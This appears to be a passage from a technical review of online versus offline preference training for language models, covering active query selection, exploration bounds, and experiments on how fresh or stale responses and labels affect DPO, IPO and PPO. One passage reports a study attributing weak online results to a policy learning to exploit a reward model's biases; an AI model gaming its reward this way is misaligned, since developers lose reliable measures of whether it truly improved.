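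A second version of the algorithm needs no such assumption about the original data. It draws the second response from an exploring policy, chosen to make the comparison with the first response as uncertain as possible without moving too far from the current policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ labels are then enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Here $\gamma=p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the better response wins when the reward gap is $B$, the largest the theory allows. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is about 26 if $B=1$ and about 3,200 if $B=4$.

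Exploration matters most when the current policy rarely writes a good response. If one response in ten is good, a batch of 16 has an 81% chance of containing at least one. If one in 10,000 is good, the chance is 0.16%, and an acquisition function can only select from the responses in the batch. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on the current policy's randomness. It adds a bonus to the training objective that is larger for response pairs whose feature differences earlier comparisons have barely explored. However, its regret analysis assumes that sampling already produces pairs that vary in every feature direction, which is itself a kind of coverage.

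### Random querying and the rare prompt

Choosing queries can also help when the responses are fixed. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case where choosing prompts at random leaves a large error. There are $N$ prompts with two responses each, and the reward depends on two features. On all but one prompt, the responses differ only in the first feature, and people prefer the response with more of it. On the remaining prompt, the better response has less of the first feature and more of the second.

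If the number of labels $T$ is much smaller than $N$, random sampling will probably never reach the unusual prompt. The fitted reward model then gives weight only to the first feature and picks the wrong response on that prompt. In this construction, the chance of that is at least 90% with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels. The wrong response's true reward is about 6.9 units lower, so under Bradley-Terry people would prefer the other response 99.9% of the time.

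Das and colleagues propose APO, an active rule that queries the prompt and response pair with the greatest uncertainty $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$. The matrix $H$ is like $\Sigma$ above, except that it weights each past comparison by $p(1-p)$. In the example, APO would query the unusual prompt first or second, because no other pair differs in the second feature.

They also prove that APO's loss falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and they contrast this with the constant loss under random sampling. The contrast is not clear-cut, because APO's bound also contains a factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest value that $1/(p(1-p))$ can take. In the 1,000-prompt example, $\kappa$ is about a million, so the bound is uninformative until APO has collected well over a million labels. APO does handle this example quickly, but the general theorem doesn't show that.

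Both results also measure loss on the *worst* prompt. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the random learner's loss is about 0.007. The loss on the unusual prompt could matter a great deal if that prompt concerns a drug overdose, but a win rate on a random sample of test prompts would almost certainly miss it.

### How much a near-tie is worth

The factor $p(1-p)$ appears in all these bounds, and it gives a rough idea of how much choosing queries could save. Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap between two responses, so that $p=\sigma(\Delta)$. *Fisher information* measures how precisely a label pins down $\Delta$. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

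$$I(\Delta)=\frac{(dp/d\Delta)^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p),$$

because the slope of the sigmoid, $dp/d\Delta$, is also $p(1-p)$.

| Reward gap | Chance the better response wins | Information per label | Labels needed to match one near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

A label is most informative when the two responses are equally likely to win, because a small change in the reward gap near zero noticeably changes the probability of winning. With a gap of 4, the better response nearly always wins, as it would with a gap of 5, so the label hardly helps distinguish the two gaps. With a hundred labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2 when the true gap is near 0 and about 0.75 when it is near 4.

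How much selection can gain therefore depends on the candidate pairs. If every pair has a gap below 1, choosing by this factor gains at most about 27% per label. If most pairs have a gap of 4, one label on a near-tie is worth about 14 labels on those pairs.

Real datasets can fall in between. Das and colleagues used a reward model to score about 17,300 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data. The preferred response's lead was between −1 and 1 for about 7,500 pairs, between 1 and 3 for 6,500, and above 3 for 3,300. If the leads are spread evenly within the first two bands and are near 4 in the third, the average information per label is about 0.145. A label on a near-tie would then be worth about 1.7 labels on random pairs. This is a rough estimate, since the reward model's scores may not match the Bradley-Terry scale.

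Two responses from the same policy will often be closer in quality than responses from a strong model and a weak one. Llama 2's annotators reported more near-ties as training went on. Fresh responses could therefore move the candidates into the range where selection can gain little from this factor, which would make fresh responses and query selection partly redundant.

Information also depends on how much the responses differ, since a comparison in the linear model contributes $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, where $z$ is the feature difference. Suppose one pair has a gap of 0 and a feature difference of length 0.1, while another has a gap of 2 and a feature difference of length 1. Along its own direction, the tied pair gives 0.0025 of information and the other gives 0.105, about 42 times as much. Selecting only for ties would therefore pick the less informative pair. If a policy's responses have become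 very similar, finding the few pairs that differ could be worth far more than 27%.

Near-ties are also hard for people to judge. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some randomness, but tired or uncertain annotators may add more. If they guess at random on half of the near-ties, the information in each near-tie label falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, which is less than a carefully judged pair with a gap of 2 provides. Xiong and colleagues cite a figure of only about 70% for how often people agree, and Das and colleagues warn that too many ambiguous labels can make the trained policy worse.

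### Which uncertainty is worth resolving

A learner can be sure which of two responses is better but very unsure how large the gap between them is. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that rules such as APO waste labels on these pairs. If the confidence interval for the gap runs from 1 to 5, the learner already knows which response people prefer. An interval from −0.3 to 0.5 is much narrower, but it includes zero, so the learner can't yet tell which response people prefer.

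They study a fixed pool of pairs, and their goal is to identify the better response in every one. Their greedy rule estimates each gap and queries the pair with the largest value of

$$D_t(z)-|\hat\theta_t^\top z|,$$

which is the half-width of the confidence interval minus the size of the estimated gap. This favours pairs that are both uncertain and close.

To show the difference, they consider $d$ pairs that share no features, so a label on one gives no information about the others. All have a gap of 1 except the last, which has a small gap $\varepsilon$. A rule that uses only interval widths needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because it keeps labelling pairs that are already settled. The greedy rule needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels against 200. In this example, the width-based rule targets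 the wrong kind of uncertainty and does no better than random querying, which would also need around 10,000 labels because only one in a hundred would go to the difficult pair.

For a more elaborate algorithm, Zhao and Jun prove a bound that adapts to the difficulty of the pool. Its leading term is proportional to

$$\rho^*=\min_{w}\max_z\frac{z^\top H(w)^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2},$$

where $w$ is the share of labels given to each pair, $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $H(w)=\sum_z w_z\,p_z(1-p_z)\,zz^\top$. The numerator is the remaining uncertainty about a pair, and the denominator is its squared reward gap. They also prove that no reliable method can beat this term by more than a factor of $1/(8\,p(1-p))$, with $p$ taken at the largest gap in the pool. This factor is about 7 if the largest gap is 4.

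The weakness is in the goal of ranking all responses correctly. In the 100-pair example, the greedy rule uses about half of its labels to order two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, and a policy that picks the wrong one loses only 0.1 on one prompt. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, since a method judged only on its top choice could confuse the second-best response with the third. They leave open how much this improves the policy trained on the reward model.

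### Exploration that gathers the wrong comparisons

Some online methods explore through *optimism*. They treat each uncertain response as if it were as good as the data allow, which leads the policy to try it. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so these methods have to measure rewards against a baseline called the calibration policy. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that these methods can fail badly if the labelled pairs don't include responses from the baseline.

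They examine VPO, a method that draws both responses from the current policy. Their example has three responses, the first with a reward of 1 and the others with 0, and the calibration policy can be one that always gives the first. If the initial pair omits the first response, nothing in the data rules out the other two being far better. VPO optimistically assigns them much higher rewards, and the updated policy almost stops writing the first response. VPO then keeps comparing the second with the third, which can never reveal that the first is better than both.

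The policy has at least a 16% chance of staying 0.5 or more below the best achievable value for $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward possible under the method's assumptions. That is about 11,000 rounds if $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

One repair is to take one of the two responses from the baseline. Li and Yan interpret *Exploratory Preference Optimization* as doing this with the reference policy as the baseline. It works poorly when the reference policy nearly always writes a bad response. The current policy then wins almost every comparison, so $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, and the labels don't show which of two good responses is better. The proven harm is much smaller here, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with probability at least 1/64.

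Li and Yan's own rule updates the baseline every round. It selects a new policy that is promising relative to the latest one, and the labeller compares a response from each. Since both policies improve, the comparisons stay informative. Meta did something similar with successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, though for other reasons.

Li and Yan's bound on the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or roughly $T^{0.52}$ when $\beta=0.1$. Guarantees for the earlier methods grow slightly more slowly, as $\sqrt{T}$, but unlike Li and Yan's, they include factors that are exponential in quantities such as $r_{\max}/\beta$.

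### What carries over to pretrained language models

A language model gives every text some probability, so the infinite loss in Song and colleagues' counterexample cannot occur, but the coverage constant can still be enormous. If the reference policy gives each word of a 100-word response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and a policy that always wrote it would require a coverage constant of about $10^{30}$. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the 7- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models. They conclude that good coverage is unrealistic for language models.

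Olmo 3 improved with offline DPO on another model's responses, which would be close to useless if these bounds described typical behaviour. Generalisation probably explains much of the gap between the bounds and this result. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. If people prefer the second to the first, a linear reward has to rank the third above both, even though the dataset never contains it. A ratio of response probabilities doesn't account for this kind of learning, so it overstates how much a fixed dataset must contain.

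The underlying problem does carry over to practice. The endless loops that Mistral's developers described are a plausible real counterpart to the unjudged third response in Song and colleagues' counterexample.

The selection results depend more heavily on assumptions that fail. Nearly all of them require a linear reward on fixed, known features, because uncertainty then has a simple formula. Xiong and colleagues point out that neural networks have no such formula, and that practical methods use substitutes such as pairing different snapshots of the policy or taking the best of several samples. Zhang and colleagues calculate uncertainty from the last layer of a frozen copy of the model, which may miss distinctions that the network learns later. Li and Yan's analysis leaves out prompts, and its bound grows with the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for text, so their warning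 about which policies should supply the pair is more useful than their rate.

Das and colleagues' example is realistic in that developers usually have far more prompts than they can afford to label. But it also requires the rare prompt to depend on a feature that cannot be learned from the common prompts. Pretrained models share features across many topics, which should make such prompts less common, though nobody has shown that it eliminates them.

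The Bradley-Terry assumption is doubtful. It implies that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but Ye and colleagues cite evidence that people's preferences are sometimes circular. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data. One scored each response separately, as Bradley-Terry requires, and the other judged the two responses together. The second was more accurate on the reasoning part of a standard test (94.8% against 87.8%) and about equal on ordinary chat. When preferences are circular, no set of reward gaps can reproduce them, and the $p(1-p)$ calculation no longer measures what a label is worth.

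## Experiments that renew the responses without choosing queries

Theory predicts a freshness effect but gives no usable estimate of its size. Researchers can measure it by training the same model once on old responses and once on current ones, with no acquisition function in either run. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind did this in unusual detail in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their policies were T5X language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. The work remains valuable mainly for its ablations, which test several explanations for the benefit of online training one at a time.

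### Two ways to use the same labels

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for human judgement and relabelled every pair with it. Both arms of the experiment learned from these relabelled pairs:

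- The offline arm trained a policy on the pairs directly.
- The online arm first trained a smaller preference model, the proxy, on the pairs. At every step the policy then wrote two new responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy trained on the result.

The loss was the same in both arms. It was IPO, a relative of DPO:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

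This loss is lowest when the gap between the two log ratios equals $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at the default $\beta=0.1$, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. At a gap of 5, training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 148.

The golden model labelled only the original pairs, so the online arm had no information about preferences that the offline arm lacked. Any advantage for the online arm had to come from fresh samples or from having a separate proxy.

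In both arms, the policy's win rate according to the golden model rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. A comparison after a fixed number of steps might therefore measure one arm at its peak and the other past it. Tang and colleagues instead plotted win rate against the KL divergence from the starting policy and compared the arms at equal divergence. They tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline arm but only one configuration for the online arm, which should have favoured offline training.

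Online training still generally did better at equal KL divergence, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness. Comparing at equal KL divergence doesn't account for the extra work online training required to generate and judge new text.

### Replaying an online run out of order

An online run produces a wider range of responses than the original dataset, because they come from a whole series of policies. That alone might explain the gain, whether or not the responses are current when the policy trains on them. Tang and colleagues tested this in three steps:

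1. They ran the online algorithm and saved every pair, with the proxy's label, in the order the run produced them.
2. They trained a new policy offline on the saved pairs in that same order. It started from the same weights and saw the same batches, so it should repeat the online run, and it did, apart from small numerical differences. Even one or two missing batches could make the two runs diverge drastically.
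3. They shuffled the saved pairs and trained offline again. The prompts, responses and labels were identical to those of the online run, but a given update might now use responses from a much earlier or much later policy.

Offline training on the shuffled pairs did little better than offline training on the original dataset, and on most of the datasets it remained far behind the online run. The policy therefore had to train on the right responses at roughly the stage when it would have written them itself, although light shuffling did little harm.

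The result also limits how much the proxy can explain, because the same proxy labelled every pair in both the shuffled and online runs.

However, shuffling moves some of the poor responses from early in an online run to the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. Tang and colleagues therefore built another offline dataset in which the final online policy, after 4,000 steps, generated both responses to each prompt and the golden model labeled them. These responses were much better than the original ones, but offline training on them improved the policy only slightly. Its win rate stayed low, far below that of the policy that had generated them.

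IPO's theory predicts the opposite, that training will improve on whichever policy generated the data. But the theory assumes that the data has full coverage, and Tang and colleagues conjecture that the final online policy's responses cover too small a range to meet that assumption in practice.

They then varied where the two responses in each pair came from:

| Source of the two responses | Effect on offline training |
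|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to the starting policy | Among the best |
| Starting policy and online policy after 800 steps | Among the best |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Little gain |

The original pairs count as close to the starting policy because supervised fine-tuning had trained that policy on both responses in every pair. It seemed critical that at least one response in a pair come from near the starting policy. Pairing responses of very different quality didn't help on its own, and neither did raising the quality of both.

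This supports the cheap compromise of sampling from the policy once before training starts, though such data won't stay current for long.

The offline policies did learn to tell which response in an original pair was better. They reached 60–70% accuracy, while the online policies stayed near or below 50%. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Offline training also lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the dataset, but lowered that of the rejected ones more. This widens the gap in the loss without teaching the policy to write the preferred response, and the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be good or bad.

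### Cases where the order matters less

On Chat Arena, training on the shuffled data came much closer to online performance, so having the right responses may be enough there, regardless of their order.

Best-of-2 training, which uses a different loss, had a similar effect on other datasets. It ignores the rejected response and trains the policy to imitate the preferred one. With this loss, offline training on the shuffled data matched online training quite well. On Chat Arena, even the original offline data did about as well as online training, or slightly better at high KL divergence. This makes sense if stale data harm training mainly through the rejected responses. Imitating a good response raises its probability whatever the current policy is, whereas pushing down a response the policy would never write can shift probability to almost any other response.

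Tang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same proxy, and compared roughly the best result each method achieved at each size. On two of the three tasks they tested, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed considerably as the policy grew. The gap between the original data and online data narrowed more slowly, and they could not tell whether it would eventually close.

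For larger models, then, more of the benefit may come from which responses the dataset contains and less from when the policy sees them. Extrapolating to the far larger models now in use is risky, but given this trend, the importance of timing is the least secure of these findings. Whether or not timing matters, training on the shuffled dataset wouldn't save a developer much, because somebody has to do an online run to produce it.

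### How far the policy has to move

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) also gave both arms the same preference data and scored the fresh samples with a reward model. To find out when fresh responses help, they built tasks in which the reward depended only on a response's length, which let them control how far the best responses were from what the starting policy usually wrote.

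| Task | Best response | Preference data | Effect of fresher responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | Close to the dataset's average length of 203 | Similar to the starting policy's responses | Almost none |
| Min Length | As short as possible | Similar to the starting policy's responses | Faster learning and a better result |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | Mostly much shorter than the starting policy's responses | Faster learning and a better result, with larger gaps during training |

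The experiments varied the freshness of responses by changing how many PPO sampled at a time. Each update used 64 responses. If PPO sampled 64, every update used responses from the current policy. If it sampled 256, the last of the four updates used responses from a policy three updates old. On Min Length, even this lag slowed learning.

On Mode Length, the policy already wrote responses of nearly the right length, so it needed to change very little and its old responses stayed relevant. The runs with the freshest data were sometimes less stable. With DPO, regenerating the responses also beat training on a fixed dataset on Min Length and Skew Length, but made no real difference on Mode Length.

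Tajwar and colleagues argue that real preference data usually resemble the harder tasks, because labellers tend to prefer longer responses than models typically write. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of ordinary instructions, fresher samples raised the reward of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with both algorithms they tried.

Another experiment varied the number of training steps taken on each fresh response, since taking more steps would reduce the generation needed per step. On Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight steps per response as with one. A method that imitated the best of several samples improved with two steps but could get worse with many more. The difference is probably because PPO ignores a response once the policy's probability for it has changed too much.

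### When the labels are fresh too

In the experiments so far, an old reward model scored the new responses. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, had a language model judge every new pair as training went on. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the labeller was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The offline arm trained on existing human labels. Human raters then compared the best version from each arm:

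| Loss and task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summarisation | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| IPO, summarisation | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC, summarisation | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

SLiC is a third loss of the same general kind. The margins are large and hold across three losses and three tasks. On summarisation, offline DPO also began to overfit after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving.

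However, the margins don't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because the online arm also had new labels from a different labeller. That labeller, PaLM 2-L, may have judged more consistently than the people who labelled the original data. It was not also the final judge, which removes one possible source of bias.

Guo and colleagues also ran a four-way comparison on summarisation that is more informative about fresh labels. It compared online and offline DPO with conventional RLHF and a version of RLHF that uses AI labels instead of human ones. Both RLHF methods score fresh samples with a fixed reward model. Raters preferred online DPO's summary 58% of the time and one of the other three methods' summaries 16% of the time, and the remaining 26% of comparisons were ties. Fresh labels may therefore add a good deal to the benefit of fresh samples. But online DPO could also have done better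 because a large language model judges summaries better than a reward model does, or because DPO suits the task better than reinforcement learning, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Weak models and their own responses

Later work has found cases where a model's own responses are worse training data than other models' responses. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train five models, comparing responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset written by other models, with the policy's own responses to the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one round, and the last column gives the share of comparisons in which PairRM preferred the policy's response to one from UltraFeedback.

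| Model | Before | After UltraFeedback responses | After own responses | Own response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

Only Llama 3 did better with its own responses. It gained about three times as much from them as from UltraFeedback, whereas Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback. Llama 3 is also the only model whose responses PairRM usually preferred to the dataset's. Fresh responses helped when they were better than the old ones, so this experiment can't separate the effect of freshness from that of quality.

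Zephyr gained more from UltraFeedback in its first round, but after that round it gained more from its own responses. A second round on the same kind of data as the first added 3.0 points, while one on its own responses added 12.5. By then PairRM preferred Zephyr's responses 66% of the time. The rule doesn't always hold, because when Zephyr's first round used its own responses, PairRM then preferred its responses 58% of the time, but UltraFeedback still worked better in the second round.

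Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so it first needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it can write good responses, comparing them is more useful. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training (2026)* makes the related point that online preference training mostly reshapes what a model can already do, because it only compares what the model produces.

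To separate freshness from quality, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on responses written by Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama 3's responses added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's added 12.7, so higher quality did not make up for lower variety. Tang and colleagues likewise had poor results with responses from their strongest policy. In the second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, Llama 3's responses added 8.6 points and Zephyr's own added 12.5. This 4-point advantage, which looks like a freshness effect, appears only with the length adjustment. Without it, the two versions scored 37.0% and 36.9%.

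Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples help most when the best responses are far from the starting policy. The results for weak models seem to contradict this, but there the output of a 2.7-billion-parameter model replaced better examples from UltraFeedback. In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, the old responses usually came from earlier versions of the same policy or from a dataset close to it, so replacing them with newer ones loses nothing.

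### Does the preferred response do most of the work?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* supports the view that response quality explains much of the gain. Its experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses ranked by a reward model. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the preferred response from "low" to "best" raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best one, varying the rejected response changed the score only within the range of 33.6% to 36.5%.

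The paper also tests a partly online method, in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy writes only the rejected ones. At small $\beta$, this is almost the same as imitating the preferred responses. Early in training the DPO gradient is roughly $\beta/2$ times a push towards the preferred response minus a push away from the rejected one. If the policy itself wrote the rejected response, the second push averages to zero:

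$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The method, which renews only the rejected responses, scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, while plain imitation of the same preferred responses scored 35.8%. On another dataset the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%. Fresh rejected responses therefore added little when the preferred ones stayed fixed. This result doesn't apply to standard iterative DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and then ranks them.

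Making 10% of the data fresh, on-policy responses raised the score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% didn't help further. Freshness and quality seem to reinforce each other here. However, in the high-quality case, the fresh data also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, by about 2 points.

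*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests why the effect of fresh responses is hard to separate from the effect of better ones. Each new round supplies better responses as well as newer ones, so an experiment that holds quality constant removes some of the effect that developers care about.

The benefit of fresh responses may also depend on the kind of task. *SIMPLEMIX (2025)*, which used DPO throughout and varied only the source of the responses, reports that on-policy data help mostly on tasks with objectively right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended requests such as creative writing. The small gap on Chat Arena fits this pattern, but the large gains for Llama 3 on AlpacaEval 2 fit it less well, since that test consists mainly of open-ended requests.

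### What the reward model adds, and what it gets wrong

Iterative DPO usually uses a separate reward model, which offline DPO lacks. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested how much of iterative DPO's gain comes from that difference. Both methods started from the same Anthropic preference data, relabelled by a golden reward model that also judged the results. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%, and three rounds of iterative DPO reached 72.7%.

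They then trained a reward model on the old data and used it to soften the old labels, without generating any new responses. Ordinary DPO uses a target probability of 1 that the preferred response wins. Their method, DP3O, uses $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the reward model's estimate of that probability. If $\hat p=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the target is 0.8. DP3O raised the win rate to 68.0%, closing about half of the gap to iterative DPO.

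The reward model may help because it is less prone to fitting wrong labels. It has a single output, while DPO's implicit reward depends on the probability of every word. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the implicit reward could memorise them but the reward model could not.

The other half of the gap reflects both fresh responses and the selection of pairs by reward gap, because iterative DPO paired the best and worst of several responses in each round. The half credited to the reward model is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' shuffled-data experiment, in which a proxy had labelled every pair and offline training still gained little. The two studies used different losses and kinds of labels, but no experiment has tested whether these differences explain the discrepancy.

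Relying on an old reward model can hurt training when the model is wrong. *CroCo (2026)*, a study of preference training across languages, compared offline DPO with an online version that sampled 16 responses and scored them with the same reward model. Offline DPO improved by about 0.6 over the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there. Online DPO remained within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. *CroCo* attributes this to the online policy learning to exploit the reward model's biases.

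Zhang, Zhou and Cai saw a more extreme failure when they flipped some of the original labels. Each round produced new responses, but the same faulty reward model evaluated them all. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO scored 37.6%, while iterative DPO fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third.

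## How old the responses can be before the gain is lost

In those last experiments, the responses were new in every round, but the labels behind the reward model never changed. Preference data can be old in two ways. *Sample age* is the number of updates a policy goes through between generating a response and training on it. *Label age* is how much the policy has changed since anyone last judged its responses. Only the labels age in PPO with a fixed reward model, while samples and labels age together in offline DPO.

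### Shuffling an online run a little

Full shuffling removed most of the online advantage in Tang and colleagues' experiments. They also tried partial shuffling, where the distance a batch moves roughly measures how old its responses are. Their online run made 4,000 updates with 32 pairs each. If shuffling moves a batch from step 1,000 to step 1,050, the new policy trains on responses suited to a policy 50 updates earlier. A full shuffle moves a batch by a third of the run on average, or about 1,300 updates.

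With light shuffling, the curve of win rate against KL divergence looked like that of the online run. As shuffling increased, performance held at first, then dropped significantly. This result is qualitative, so it shows that training can tolerate somewhat old responses but not how many updates old they can be. Shuffling is also an imperfect stand-in for age because moving some batches later moves others earlier. The policy then trains on some responses from a more advanced version of itself, which can't happen in a real pipeline.

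The proxy had already labelled every pair, so shuffling changed only the age of the samples. Tang and colleagues examined label age separately. They took pairs from ten evenly spaced points in an online run and checked the proxy's choices against the golden model's. The proxy became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data the proxy had learned from, even though the samples were fresh. They think this partly explains why the win rate eventually falls.

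### Generating responses less often

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested specific lags in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They wanted to save time by running generation and training simultaneously on separate processors, which means training on slightly old responses. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using one fixed reward model to score all the responses. In each cycle, the model generated enough responses for $N$ updates and was then trained on them, so the responses were current at the first update and $N-1$ updates old at the last. They varied $N$ from 1 to 64 over 256 updates, so at $N=64$ the model generated new responses only four times.

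PPO did about equally well at $N=1$ and $N=2$, and its win rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of $N$. However, the curve of win rate against KL divergence was about the same for every $N$. Staleness slowed the policy's progress along that curve, whereas heavy shuffling had lowered the win rate at a given KL divergence. The difference may arise because PPO ignores responses whose probabilities have changed too much, so stale data would go unused instead of pushing the policy in the wrong direction. If so, longer training could recover some of the lost win rate.

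The choice of loss mattered a lot. PPO was the best method at $N=1$, but both it and RLOO, a simpler relative, deteriorated badly as $N$ grew. Online DPO was the most robust and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. It trains on two responses per prompt, while the others use one. To test whether this explained its robustness, Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried imitating the better of two responses. That method lost performance too, so they suggest that DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a better response with a worse one.

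This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffling did little harm to best-of-2 training, which suggested that stale data hurt training through the rejected response. The two groups created staleness in different ways, and the disagreement is unresolved.

They do agree that larger policies tolerate older responses better. With a 410-million-parameter policy, online DPO at $N=16$ and $N=32$ ended far from the best result, but with 2.8 billion parameters even $N=64$ ended close to it. Using a larger reward model did not increase this tolerance.

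Training on responses from the model as it was one update earlier did not visibly reduce the gain. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot with and without this lag, and both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses, up from 31.8% before online DPO. The lagged version took 38% less time to train.

They also tried making two or three updates on each batch, for cases where generation or labelling is the slow step. This raised the win rate for a given number of responses in the two smaller models, but the policy had to move further from its starting point to reach the same win rate.

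### Lags of up to 100 updates

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Every $s$ updates, they copied the latest weights to the model generating the responses. They also ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average of a group, but they ran it only with current responses. An automatic checker marked the mathematics answers, and a fixed reward model picked the best and worst responses to chat requests.

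| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

On mathematics, renewing the responses every 100 updates gave essentially the whole online gain. On chat, renewing them every 10 updates ($s=10$) gave nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4-1106. On Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o, the score was 7 points lower at $s=10$ than at $s=1$, but the difference was less than 2 points in the other three combinations of test and judge.

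Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on chat was too unstable at $s=100$ with their settings. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, so the policy would have gone through all of them about three times before the generator changed. The small prompt set may therefore have contributed to the instability as much as the lag did.

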